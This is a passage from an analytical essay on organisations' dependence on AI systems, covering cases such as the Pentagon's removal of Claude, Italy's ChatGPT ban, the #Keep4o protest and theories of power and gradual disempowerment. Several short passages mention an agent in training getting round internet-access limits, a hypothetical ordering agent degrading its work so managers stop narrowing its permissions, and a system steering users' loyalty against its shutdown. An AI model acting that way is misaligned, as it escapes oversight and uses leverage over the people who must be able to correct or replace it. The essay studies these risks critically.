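One example is SWIFT, the Belgian cooperative whose messaging network banks use to arrange international payments. After the attacks of September 2001, the US Treasury used SWIFT's records to trace terrorist finance. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT cut off Iranian banks, which had no comparable network to join.

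An AI service with close substitutes is a much weaker chokepoint. Suppose a vendor has ten customers and its rival has room for two more. If the vendor expels one customer, that customer can move to the rival, losing only the cost of switching. Expelling all ten would leave eight without a service, but the vendor would lose all its income. A government that could order the vendor to close would not lose that income, so its threat is more credible than the vendor's. Cutting off access is also more effective deeper in the supply chain, if the rivals all rent computers from one cloud company or buy chips from one maker.

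A vendor's ability to observe its customers' work depends less on whether substitutes exist. Except where contracts or technical safeguards prevent it, the vendor can see the requests customers send for as long as they stay, and they may stay because they like the product. Spreading work over four vendors weakens each one's power to deny service, but it lets four companies see part of the work instead of one. A hospital worried about a cut-off could therefore reasonably want more suppliers than one worried about confidentiality.

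Farrell and Newman's theory is about states, and it assumes that somebody recognises the hub and can act through it. It applies better to the power to cut off a whole region's pharmacies than to everyday bargaining over fees, which depends on how easily a single customer could leave.

### What financial authorities have said

Banks and insurers rely on one another daily, so their regulators have paid more attention to joint failure than most. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the financial system as a whole, warned that reliance on a small number of AI providers could create systemic risk if one were disrupted, especially if firms could not switch quickly to another. In a survey that the Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority published in November 2024, the three leading suppliers accounted for 73 percent of the cloud providers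 that firms named and 44 percent of the model providers. These figures suggest that firms have less choice of cloud provider than of model provider, although customers are less likely to think about the cloud provider.

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national authorities, reported in October 2025 that most of them were still in the early stages of monitoring AI use and lacked complete data and common definitions. The report's case study was reliance on a few suppliers of generative AI. A month later, European supervisors named 19 technology companies as critical to the financial sector under the EU's resilience rules. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic.

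Britain has a similar regime, but in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee complained that the government had not yet designated any company under it. The committee also asked for stress tests specific to AI. If those tests examine one bank at a time, they will produce the same result as when the ten organisations each tried out their own fallback plans. A useful test would simulate every bank losing the same provider on the same day.

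## What outages, bans and forced removals reveal

Real withdrawals can partly substitute for such a test. When an AI system breaks, a government bans it or a customer orders its removal, the effects roughly measure how much people depended on it.

Outages, bans and permanent removals measure different things. An outage of a few hours shows what people lose before they have had time to adapt. A ban lasting several weeks shows how far they adapt by finding a substitute, going back to older methods or getting round the ban. When an organisation removes a system for good, the time the removal takes is the organisation's exit time.

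Earlier examples treated the removal loss as a total for a fixed period, such as a year. To compare withdrawals of different lengths, let $w$ be the value of a user's work per week with the system, and let $r(t)$ be its value per week once the system has been gone for $t$ weeks. Then

$$\text{loss over } T \text{ weeks} = \int_0^T [\,w - r(t)\,]\,dt.$$

Multiplying up the loss from the first few hours of an outage can underestimate the loss from a long one, because most work can wait an hour, or overestimate it, because people eventually adapt. If the pharmacies' ordering agent stops for an hour, the orders go out an hour late and the loss is close to zero. If it stops for a week, wards start to run out of medicines. After three months, the hospitals may have hired temporary buyers, and the weekly loss may be falling again.

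Users who lose an AI system may do worse than if they had never adopted it. Outages, bans and forced removals are a poor guide to the size of this shortfall, because nobody can observe how the same users would have fared if they had never adopted the system.

### The Pentagon's removal of Claude

The US Department of Defense removed Claude from its systems in 2026 after a dispute over contract terms. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. On 27 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the department six months to stop using Anthropic's products. A written order on 6 March required staff to remove them "as soon as practical", and within 180 days at most, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

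By then the department had used Claude for a year or more. Anthropic said in a court filing that this use began in March 2025, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, while a BBC report carried by MyJoyOnline says that the US government and military had used the company's tools since 2024. Claude was the first advanced AI model the military allowed on its classified networks. Analysts used it to search and summarise large amounts of data, partly through Maven, an intelligence and targeting platform that Palantir operates.

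A source close to Palantir told Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* that swapping models was simple. But any replacement needed security approval, and Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official now at Georgetown University, said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. She also worried that experienced users would make mistakes during the change, because they had learned where Claude tends to go wrong and would keep checking for those errors while the new model made different ones.

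In March, Reuters interviewed Pentagon staff, former officials and contractors for a report carried by Air Force Times. Two people said Maven used many prompts and workflows built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and one of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. An official said staff were now doing some searches of large datasets by hand, in programs such as Excel. Developers complained that they would lose the agents they had built to sift through data.

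One Pentagon technologist said staff were "slow-rolling" the replacement of Claude because they were still using it to create workflows, so it was becoming harder to replace even after the order to stop using it. A chief information officer at a federal agency also planned to go slowly, hoping the government and Anthropic would settle before the deadline.

The removal then went as follows:

| Date in 2026 | Days since 27 February | Event |
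|---|---|---|
| 8 June | 101 | The department is still testing replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI |
| 27 August | 181 | Hegseth's six months end |
| 2 September | 187 | The 180 days in the written order end |
| 10 September | 195 | A senior official says that about 90 percent has moved |
| 5 October | 220 | The department announces that it has stopped using Anthropic's products |

The June entry comes from Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). The official in September was Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering. Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that Michael expected to finish moving classified systems off Anthropic by the end of the month. In October, the department also confirmed to MeriTalk that it had stopped.

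His figure of 90 percent is hard to interpret without knowing what he was counting. If nine out of ten systems had moved but the tenth handled half of all requests, only half of the work would have moved.

Michael also said that all the Maven work had moved "months ago". But several of the BBC's sources said that Palantir had built Claude into Maven, and people familiar with the matter said that the department was still using Claude for intelligence work and operations against Iran in the week before the announcement. Both accounts could be true if that later use was outside Maven, or if Maven had a new default model while some older workflows still relied on Claude. Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic and had an interest in presenting the move as a success. Several of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and one was describing a demonstration of Maven from earlier in the year.

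### How to read the seven months

The department missed Hegseth's deadline by 39 days, although it was in a strong position to meet it. Its leaders wanted to remove Claude and could order staff to comply. Other vendors were eager to replace it, and Scientific American reported that OpenAI announced a deal for the classified networks within hours of the formal blacklisting. A customer with less authority over its staff, or with no other vendor available, would probably have taken longer to remove a system that its staff used as heavily.

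But the removal was also much faster than some people had expected. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters in March that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. The department announced the end of its use of the old system after a little over seven months. Perhaps it approved the new models faster than usual, or put them into systems that already had approval. A reviewer who relied on the 18-month estimate would have thought the department more than twice as locked in as it turned out to be.

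The technical work may not have needed the full seven months. The United States and Israel attacked Iran the day after Hegseth set his deadline, and an intelligence service has good reason not to change its tools during a war. Staff who hoped for a settlement also had a reason to wait. Kahn took the delay as evidence that such systems are "not just plug and play", but the department has not explained the delay.

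The figure could also be too low. The department announced that it had stopped using Claude, but not that it had replaced it everywhere. If some analysts still search their data in Excel, or nobody has rebuilt the developers' agents, part of the exit is unfinished. Defence contractors also have to complete their own removals. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warned in November that government contractors who rely on Anthropic's models still faced legal risk and disruption.

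Claude was also less deeply embedded than the pharmacies' ordering agent. Kahn described the military's version as closer to a chatbot on top of existing software than to an agent acting on its own, and it had no connection to weapons. The military could go back to Excel because its staff had stayed and still knew how to work that way. The hospitals had lost most of their buyers after three years of using the ordering agent.

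Nobody has published a measurement of how much the department's work suffered. In March, one contractor called Claude the best model and said that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same query. In September, Michael said that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found Grok far faster than either. Both may have been right at the time, because vendors released new models in between.

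Another official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much as four hours on government systems. The official blamed the department's unclassified AI platform, which offered no way to build agents or connect a model to an inbox, so a better model on the same platform might have helped very little.

The dispute also shows that a customer can depend heavily on a system and still refuse its supplier's terms. The department's leaders accepted a disruptive removal during a war rather than two restrictions in a contract. In the bargaining model, this means they valued unrestricted use, or the precedent, more than what they expected to lose. They may have underestimated the loss, since it fell mainly on analysts and developers who had no say in the decision and could only delay the removal. Anthropic did not give in either, although it says the blacklisting has cost it billions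 of dollars in lost business, according to CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*.

The courts could still reopen the question. A federal judge in California sided with Anthropic on 27 August in a challenge to wider restrictions, but on 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, and on 18 November the government urged the full court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably rehear the case, given its record in similar disputes. If Anthropic wins and the Pentagon lets its staff choose, their choices would help to show whether they had stayed with Claude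 because they preferred it or because switching was difficult.

### Nineteen days without Claude Fable 5

A second withdrawal in 2026 affected far more people but seems to have revealed much less dependence. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and a more powerful model, Mythos 5, on 9 June. Three days later the US government imposed export controls, after researchers at Amazon described a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. According to The Tech Portal, the government ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals. The company could not reliably check every user's nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone.

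Fable 5 returned on 1 July, with new software to detect the kind of request the researchers had used. Mythos 5 remained available only to a small number of vetted American organisations.

Few customers could have rebuilt a workflow around Fable 5 or dismissed anyone because of it in three days, and the suspension did not cover older models such as Claude Opus 4.8. For most users, the removal loss was therefore roughly the difference between the new model and the one they had used the week before, which is a lost benefit with almost no shortfall. If the government had also suspended Opus 4.8, the 19 days would have tested work that people had been building for much longer.

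TechRadar's *AI vendor dependency is becoming a resilience risk*, an opinion piece by a director at the company Origina, is gloomier. It claims that many organisations lost a business-critical capability overnight, but names none and gives no figures. The loss could have been serious for any customers who had planned a product launch around the new model. But a model available only from a Tuesday to a Friday seems unlikely to have become critical to many businesses.

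The piece is more convincing when it argues that a policy decision can stop a service as completely as a technical fault can. The order concerned foreign nationals, but American users also lost access because Anthropic had no way to comply that affected only foreign nationals. A reviewer assessing what might interrupt a system would therefore have to include rules aimed at other people.

### Italy's four weeks without ChatGPT

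Bans can show more than a single removal can, because researchers can compare the people affected with similar people elsewhere. At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and access returned on 28 April. Two studies used public records from the code-hosting site GitHub to study how the ban affected Italian programmers' work.

Both used a method called difference in differences. They measured how activity changed in Italy and subtracted the change in comparison countries over the same period:

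$$\text{effect} = (\text{Italy}_{\text{after}} - \text{Italy}_{\text{before}}) - (\text{others}_{\text{after}} - \text{others}_{\text{before}}).$$

The subtraction removes anything that affected all the countries alike, such as a holiday or a fault at GitHub. It works only if activity in Italy would have followed the same path as activity elsewhere without the ban. Both studies checked for differences in trend before the ban and found none that were significant.

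Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, compared four working days before the ban with four after it. Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, followed programmers for 16 weeks, including the ban and the four weeks after it. Their results differ:

| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Users in the data | Over 36,000 | 88,022 |
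| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Main measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work that day | New projects, code changes and proposed changes per week |
| Effect on all users | No significant change | Down 6.4% |
| Effect on less experienced users | More active, by about 10% in the first two working days | Down 15.2% |

Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italians became less likely to close issues (reported bugs or requests). The chance of closing one on a given day fell by 0.45 percentage points, from an average of about 1.4 percent. They suggest that beginners gained from the ban because ChatGPT had been giving them faulty code they struggled to correct, or had simply distracted them.

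The different lengths of the periods studied cannot fully explain the disagreement. Bonabi and colleagues estimate that output fell by 7.9 percent in the first week of the ban, which includes the four days on which Kreitmeir and Raschky found no overall effect. A yes-or-no measure would miss a programmer who made two changes in a day instead of five, but Kreitmeir and Raschky report similar results when they measured the amount of output. In an earlier version of their study, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), their preferred measure was the number of software releases. They also defined inexperience more broadly, including accounts created since 2017, about half the sample, while Bonabi and colleagues looked at the newest quarter.

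The longer study gives some idea of how people adapted. Compared with the week before the ban, and allowing for changes in the other countries, output was down by 7.9 percent in the first week, 2.9 in the second, 0.7 in the third and 7.4 in the fourth. Each figure has a margin of error of roughly 7 or 8 points, so the apparent recovery over the first three weeks and the decline in the fourth may be mostly noise.

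When access returned, output went back to about its old level but not above it, so the programmers apparently did not make up the lost work over the next four weeks. Bonabi and colleagues say that novices had still not fully recovered.

Some people evaded the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky found a sudden rise in Italian searches for virtual private networks and in the use of Tor, both of which hide a user's location. Anyone who kept using ChatGPT this way made the measured loss smaller than the true loss. Bonabi and colleagues found similar effects when they looked only at the first week, before many people were likely to have set up such tools.

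The studies also disagree about which alternatives were available during the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky write that Claude and Google's Bard were still accessible, but Bonabi and colleagues give later European release dates for both. GitHub's Copilot, which completes lines of code, remained available. Bonabi and colleagues found similar losses in programming languages that Copilot supported and in those it did not, so few people seem to have switched to it. If their release dates are right, the ban was closer to losing every chatbot than to losing one vendor, and most programmers had to fall back on their own skills and ordinary web searches.

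The average drop of 6.4 percent includes people who never used ChatGPT. If 30 percent of the programmers had been using it, and only they produced less, their output would have fallen by about 21 percent. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes another study that compared developers who differed in their AI use and found that generative AI was associated with 2.4 percent more code changes.

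Both results provide little evidence about dependence in 2026. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy blocked it, so people had little time to lose skills or leave posts unfilled. It also wrote worse code than current systems and did not carry out long tasks by itself. A similar ban today would probably disrupt programmers' work much more, and researchers could measure the effect with the same two research designs.

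### Four working days without AI

In the more recent *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues asked ten heavy users in South Korea to avoid language models for four working days, to see where they noticed the absence. Participants wrote a diary entry whenever they felt the urge to use one, and the researchers interviewed them afterwards. Six were students, and the others were a DJ, a content creator, a junior developer and a private English teacher.

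The participants often underestimated how long a task would take without AI, and the teacher rearranged her schedule or worked overtime. Some accepted lower standards. One graduate student, who usually had ChatGPT correct her English emails to her professor, decided during the study they didn't have to be perfect. Several were reluctant to ask other people for help because they thought it would be a burden, though two who asked found people more helpful than AI.

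Others put tasks off until the study was over. People can do this for four days, particularly when they all know the end date, but they cannot put off a month's work in the same way. Delaying tasks also makes the loss look smaller than it is, because the harm comes later.

The study probably missed the people who would have found it hardest to stop using AI. One student said that a coding assignment that week would have kept her from taking part, because she had never done one without ChatGPT. The study had ten volunteers and no comparison group, so Oh and colleagues cannot estimate how common such dependence is. They argue that the difficulties reflect how people have reorganised their work around AI rather than a loss of skill. The diaries cannot be used to distinguish between the two, because nobody tested the participants' unaided work before they began using AI.

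### What executives expect to happen

Most organisations have never tried to remove an AI system, so surveys can only measure their expectations. IBM's research institute and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,000 senior executives in 16 countries between February and April 2026. IDM reports that 71 percent said switching their main AI vendor or model would be difficult, and 81 percent expected severe or critical disruption if a vendor were down for seven days. The executives also reported an average of six AI-related disruptions in the previous two years, so they had some experience of shorter failures.

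About 73 percent described their AI as intentionally multi-vendor. Together with the 81 percent, this means at least 54 percent gave both answers, so many executives with several vendors still feared losing one. This may be because separate business units had made their own choices, which 69 percent gave as a main reason for having several vendors. If the finance department uses one vendor and the warehouse another, the company has two vendors but neither department has a fallback.

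Of the executives surveyed, 72 percent said they would pay their AI vendors 20 percent more for greater flexibility. Their answers didn't commit them to paying, however, and they might hesitate if they actually had to.

IBM sells software and consulting to companies that want more control over their AI, so it benefits if executives worry about being locked in. The answers may still be true, but there is reason to be cautious about how the survey questions were framed and which findings IBM chose to publicise. IBM also reports that the 7 percent of organisations with the most advanced controls protect 55 percent more operating profit from AI disruptions. These organisations may also be better managed in other ways, so the controls may not be the cause.

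Executives may also misjudge how difficult switching would be. In the same survey, 91 percent said they did not fully understand their organisation's dependencies on AI vendors, models and infrastructure, so at least 62 percent must have called switching difficult without fully knowing what they would have to switch. Saunders' estimate for the Pentagon turned out to be too long, but an executive who has overlooked half the places where a system is in use is likely to underestimate the time needed.

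## Who holds the influence: the system, its operator or its developer

The hospitals' dependence on their ordering agent could give influence to the developer that trained the underlying model, the operator that runs the service, or the system itself. One company may be both developer and operator, as OpenAI is for ChatGPT, but the two roles let it do different things.

| Holder | What it could do to the pharmacies | What limits it |
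|---|---|---|
| Developer | Withdraw the model or change how it behaves | The operator can build on another model |
| Operator | Raise the fee, ask for data, cut support | The hospitals can leave, and the contract may forbid it |
| System | Stop ordering, or order badly, when people refuse it something | The operator can replace it |

A government can also act through a developer, as the United States did when its export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5.

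Developers routinely withdraw models without any dispute. According to TecAdmin's *GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and o3 Shutdown on 11 Dec 2026* (2026), OpenAI gave customers six months' notice before removing these models from its API. Versions that customers have trained further on their own data stop working the same day, and software that still requests an old model gets an error. OpenAI's recommended replacement for GPT-5 mini costs $1 per million input tokens, up from $0.25, and $5 per million output tokens, up from $2, although a cheaper model may be enough for simple work. If the ordering agent ran on GPT-5 mini, its operator would have to move it to another model by the deadline and test it again. If the switch changed their orders, the pharmacies might never learn why.

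The system is in a weaker position than its importance suggests. To bargain with the pharmacies, the agent would have to be able to withhold its work, or do it worse, in response to something people had done. Even without a threat, managers might learn to leave the agent's permissions alone if orders went wrong for a fortnight each time they narrowed them. But this would work only if the agent kept track of the changes and nobody compared its results before and after each change. The operator, which has several hundred other customers to keep, could also replace the model. The hospitals need their orders placed and have little reason to care which model does it.

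A system that could do none of this might still benefit if people protect it without being asked. The pharmacy managers would oppose a month of safety tests for their own reasons, and some Pentagon staff slowed the removal of Claude because they were still using it.

### OpenAI's threat to leave Cursor

Cursor became popular partly because it let programmers choose among several companies' models. Cursor is the operator, and OpenAI is one of the developers whose models it offers. SpaceX, which had absorbed Elon Musk's company xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026) that it intended to stop supplying models to Cursor on 12 November.

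The contract gave OpenAI a limited time to cancel after a change of owner. OpenAI wrote that it could not be confident SpaceX would keep to its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. It gave the longest notice the contract allowed but would not supply new models during the notice period. Nothing would stop working immediately, but Cursor would fall further behind other editors with each new OpenAI model.

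Cursor was well placed to cope with losing OpenAI's models. Its co-founder Michael Truell said that they served about 5 percent of user traffic and that Cursor had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure", according to The Indian Express' *The SpaceX-Cursor acquisition just cost developers access to OpenAI's models* (2026). Truell had an interest in making the loss sound small, but Cursor had other suppliers. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* (2026) reports that one of Anthropic's co-founders promised more computing power for Claude in Cursor.

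Programmers could also have paid OpenAI directly and connected their own accounts to the editor. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI is leaving Cursor in November* (2026), this would have worked for chat and agent requests but not for autocomplete or for agents running in the cloud. Some of what they stood to lose therefore depended on how Cursor had built OpenAI's models into its product, which gives Cursor, the operator, influence over programmers that OpenAI, the developer, doesn't have.

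On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new deadline, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December OpenAI announced a new agreement that keeps its models in the editor, which SpaceX had just renamed Grok Build, and adds newer ones, including Astra. *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX's Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the agreement strengthens protections on the use of the models and their outputs. OpenAI said technical progress by both companies had made the agreement possible.

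OpenAI's threat may have made SpaceX accept safeguards it would otherwise have refused. But OpenAI may also have needed the customers. TechCrunch guessed, according to Clubic, that OpenAI wanted more revenue before going public. OpenAI has not explained its change of mind, and neither company disclosed the financial terms, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell which side gave up more. For three months, programmers who had chosen Cursor for its range of models did not know which ones they would keep, because two of their suppliers were in a dispute.

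### The users who protected GPT-4o

OpenAI had met much stronger resistance a year earlier, in August 2025, when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT and cut off most users' access to the older model. Thousands protested under the hashtag #Keep4o. OpenAI brought GPT-4o back within days, as Futurism's *ChatGPT Users Are Crashing Out Because OpenAI Is Retiring the Model* (2026) recounts.

Huiqian Lai of Syracuse University analysed 1,482 English-language X posts about the protest, from 381 accounts over nine days. The Decoder's *New research suggests AI model updates are now "significant social events"* describes the findings. About 13 percent of the posts referred to practical dependence, from people who had built GPT-4o into their work and thought GPT-5 did it worse. About 27 percent showed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and some of these users had named it.

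Lai concluded that users' loss of choice, rather than either kind of dependence, turned individual complaints into a collective protest. About half of the posts that described the change as forced or imposed also demanded rights, compared with 15 percent of posts with little or no such language. Grief was about equally common in both groups, at 12.9 to 17.1 percent. Lai treats the link between this language and demands for rights as suggestive because few posts used such language. The sample includes only people who posted about the protest, so it cannot show how many ChatGPT users depended on GPT-4o.

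A few users considered moving to Google's Gemini, but many felt that their companion could not exist on another model. In the bargaining model, their difficulty was mainly the very low value $B$ of the best substitute, rather than the switching cost $S$, because they wanted that particular model and not just the service it provided. A developer can cause such a loss without removing anything. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports a study in which some users of AI companions grieved after a personality update.

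OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, about six months after bringing it back. More than 20,000 people had signed a petition against the retirement, according to Eastern Eye's *OpenAI retires ChatGPT-4o, leaving loyal users grappling with loss*. OpenAI reported that only about 0.1 percent of customers were using the model each day. By then, plaintiffs in several lawsuits had blamed it for harm to users, including deaths.

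The protesters had some lasting effect. OpenAI said that feedback from GPT-4o's users had shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. The campaign was still going in October 2026, according to *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 量子位. One supporter proposed that OpenAI release the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the company would not have to keep running it.

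A similar protest in China had achieved less by August 2026, when *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* (姜, 2026) described it. At least two large platforms shut down users' custom companion agents on 15 July, the day new rules on humanlike AI took effect. Users complained together and some sued, but a month later the platforms had not responded publicly. OpenAI was free to bring GPT-4o back, whereas the new rules limited what the Chinese platforms could offer.

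Customers' reliance could also affect how far a developer restricts its own models for safety. In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got round limits on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause training, evaluation and tool-using work for its most capable models. The Press Trust of India and the Associated Press reported this mainly as a pause in training. A company whose customers rely on its released models has a commercial reason to restrict unreleased models first, but a failure during training is also a good safety reason to stop training first. OpenAI said it would resume when it was confident of additional safeguards, but this doesn't show whether customers' needs influenced the scope of the pause.

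### Whether unused influence is power

GPT-4o stayed in service for six more months because people wanted to keep it. The extension did not require any planning or even a request from the model. Political theorists disagree about whether such influence is power.

In *The Concept of Power* (1957), the American political scientist Robert Dahl proposed that A has power over B to the extent that A can get B to do something B would not otherwise do. He measured the amount by comparing two probabilities. If $w$ is something A does and $x$ is B's response, then

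$$M = P(x \mid w) - P(x \mid \text{not } w).$$

Suppose the hospitals plan to take the ordering agent offline for a month of safety tests. They cancel the tests with a probability of 0.7 if the operator objects and 0.2 if it says nothing. The operator's power by this measure is the difference, 0.5. After a few objections, the hospitals learn to expect them and cancel with a probability of 0.7 whether or not the operator speaks. The measure falls to zero, although the hospitals defer to the operator more than before.

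Steven Lukes's *Power: A Radical View* (1974) discusses a real case of this kind, the political scientist Matthew Crenson's comparison of two polluted steel towns in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949. Gary, which owed its existence and prosperity to one company, U.S. Steel, did not do so until 1962. Crenson argued that U.S. Steel hardly had to do anything, because its reputation for power kept people from raising the issue. The towns' party organisations also differed in strength, so dependence on one employer may not explain the whole delay.

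Lukes also thought that someone can exercise power without knowing its effects if they could have discovered them, but not if nobody could have known them. By that standard, an operator cannot use ignorance as an excuse if it never asked how many buyers the hospitals still employ. In the book's second edition (2005), Lukes accepted that he had been wrong to define power by its exercise, because power is a capacity that its holder may never use.

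The philosopher Peter Morriss had defended that view in *Power: A Philosophical Analysis* (1987). His "exercise fallacy" is the mistake of confusing power with its use, and his "vehicle fallacy" is the mistake of confusing it with the resources that make it possible. A plan reviewer who sees no power until an operator makes a demand commits the exercise fallacy, and one who looks for power only in the resource budget commits the vehicle fallacy. Emerson's definition avoids both because it counts the resistance A could overcome, whatever A owns and whether or not A tries.

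If power is an ability to bring about outcomes, the operator has power over the hospitals even if it never raises its fee. GPT-4o probably had very little power. It benefited from its users' loyalty, but there is no sign that it could have started or stopped their protest. Keith Dowding, in *Rational Choice and Political Power* (1991), uses the term "systematic luck" for groups that get what they want without trying because of their place in society. Systematic luck seems to describe GPT-4o's reprieve better than power does. A more capable system that talked to the same devoted users every day might learn to direct their loyalty, and would then also have power.

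Users' resistance makes it harder for a safety team to switch a system off, whether the system has power or is just lucky that its users want to keep it. The distinction matters more for what could happen next, because a system with power could choose what to demand as well as stay running.

Morriss thought that people ask about power for different purposes. Someone planning what to do needs to know what others could do to them, and someone assigning blame needs to know who could have acted differently. People also ask about power to judge whole societies, and Morriss argued that it counts against a society if its members are powerless and would have more power under other arrangements, even if nobody is to blame.

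### How people could lose influence without anyone taking it

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply that kind of judgement to AI and humanity as a whole. Ammann, who later revised the Safeguarded AI thesis, is a co-author. The paper argues that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and because these systems need human labour and thought, so they cannot neglect people altogether. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have made up around 60 percent of national output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70 percent.

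If AI systems come to do most work better or more cheaply than people, businesses and governments will need people's work less. People who no longer earn much have less to spend, so businesses give less weight to what they want. A government funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens than one funded by taxes on their work. These losses of influence can reinforce one another, because companies that gain from replacing people can spend some of the money on influencing laws and public opinion. This could happen without any AI system seeking power, and Kulveit and colleagues argue that making each system follow its designers' intentions would not prevent it.

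By Emerson's equation, workers have power over an economy to the extent that it depends on them, so they lose power when it stops needing them. The pharmacies are a small-scale example. As the hospitals came to depend on the agent, its operator gained influence, and the 24 buyers who left lost the power to stop the hospitals' orders by going on strike. Kulveit and colleagues are mainly concerned with losses like the buyers', which would occur even if many competing vendors supplied the agents and none could demand a higher fee.

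Competition may push organisations to rely on AI with less human oversight, because those that insist on close oversight may fall behind those that don't. People may also stop learning skills that they expect AI to take over, which would make AI more necessary. In the milder outcome, people remain rich but have little say over the economy. In the harsher one, AI systems outbid them for land and energy until people struggle to meet basic needs.

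*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* points out that delegation alone is not disempowerment. People may still have the right to decide, the option to replace the systems, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. The loss becomes permanent only if none of these offers a realistic way back, and each step towards that point needs its own evidence. This is a good reply to anyone who treats every use of AI as a loss of control. However, the right to replace a system is only as useful as the available fallback. The hospitals still have every legal right to dismiss the ordering agent, but with six buyers and an outdated spreadsheet, they would need half a year to manage without it.

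Another reply is that people can have influence without being needed for their work. Pensioners in many countries live on savings and public payments, yet governments take their votes seriously. Kulveit and colleagues accept that people might keep their wealth through ownership or redistribution, but expect people's role in economic decisions to diminish. They could add that workers support pensions partly because they expect to retire themselves, and that a society run mostly by AI would lack this motive. Still, pensioners can keep their political rights for decades after they stop working, so a decline in human influence would not have to be quick or automatic.

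People could also use AI systems that serve them faithfully to notice what they are losing and to coordinate against it. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, because anyone who holds back alone loses to competitors who do not. A government could largely remove that difficulty if it could bind all the competitors at once. China's rules on humanlike AI suggest that this is possible, since large platforms removed a whole class of agents on one day despite their users' distress. But companion agents are much easier to give up than systems that order medicines or run factories, and a government would face far more opposition if it waited until businesses could not work without such systems.

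### The developers' rules for their models

AI developers' rules about influence and reliance mostly concern what a model tries to do. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) asks Claude not to seek or keep power in unauthorised ways and not to undermine people's ability to correct or shut it down. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (December 2025 version) forbids models to adopt goals of their own, such as preserving themselves or accumulating computing power, data or credentials. The ordering agent could obey all these rules while the hospitals became dependent on it by letting 24 buyers go.

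OpenAI tells its models to support users' ties with other people and to avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance. This guidance would apply to a companion like the ones GPT-4o's users described, but hardly to a system that a pharmacy values for placing orders on time. China's rules have a similar limit, because they forbid providers from inducing emotional dependence.

Anthropic's broader rule is that Claude should not foster reliance that is against a person's genuine interest, judged by whether the person would, on reflection, endorse that reliance. Claude can write code for someone who doesn't want to learn to write it, but should give a different kind of help if the person wants to improve their own skills.

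That test can cover dependence that comes from ordinary good service, but it is hard to apply to an organisation. Everyone who came to rely on the ordering agent could reflect on their own reliance and sensibly endorse it, without considering how hard it would be for the hospitals as a whole to do without the agent. In its constitution, Anthropic also warns against giving AI systems high-stakes power that could become effectively irrevocable, and urges extreme caution about such decisions. The hospitals came to depend on the agent through many small decisions, none of which was of that kind.

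OpenAI's document comes closer to addressing the problem in its instructions on side effects, under which a model should consider the unintended consequences of its actions and tell people about them. A planner could count the loss of a fallback as one of these consequences and warn the hospitals before they approve the plan. But it would first have to predict staffing decisions that the hospitals' directors had not yet made.

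## Whether formal measures of power and side effects register dependence

A planner that must warn about the dependencies its plan will create needs a way to count them. AI safety researchers have proposed several formulas for an agent's power and for how much it disturbs its surroundings. They were thinking of agents that resist being switched off or break things while pursuing a goal. Dependence is largely a loss of people's ability to do things without the agent, but most of these formulas describe the agent's own abilities.

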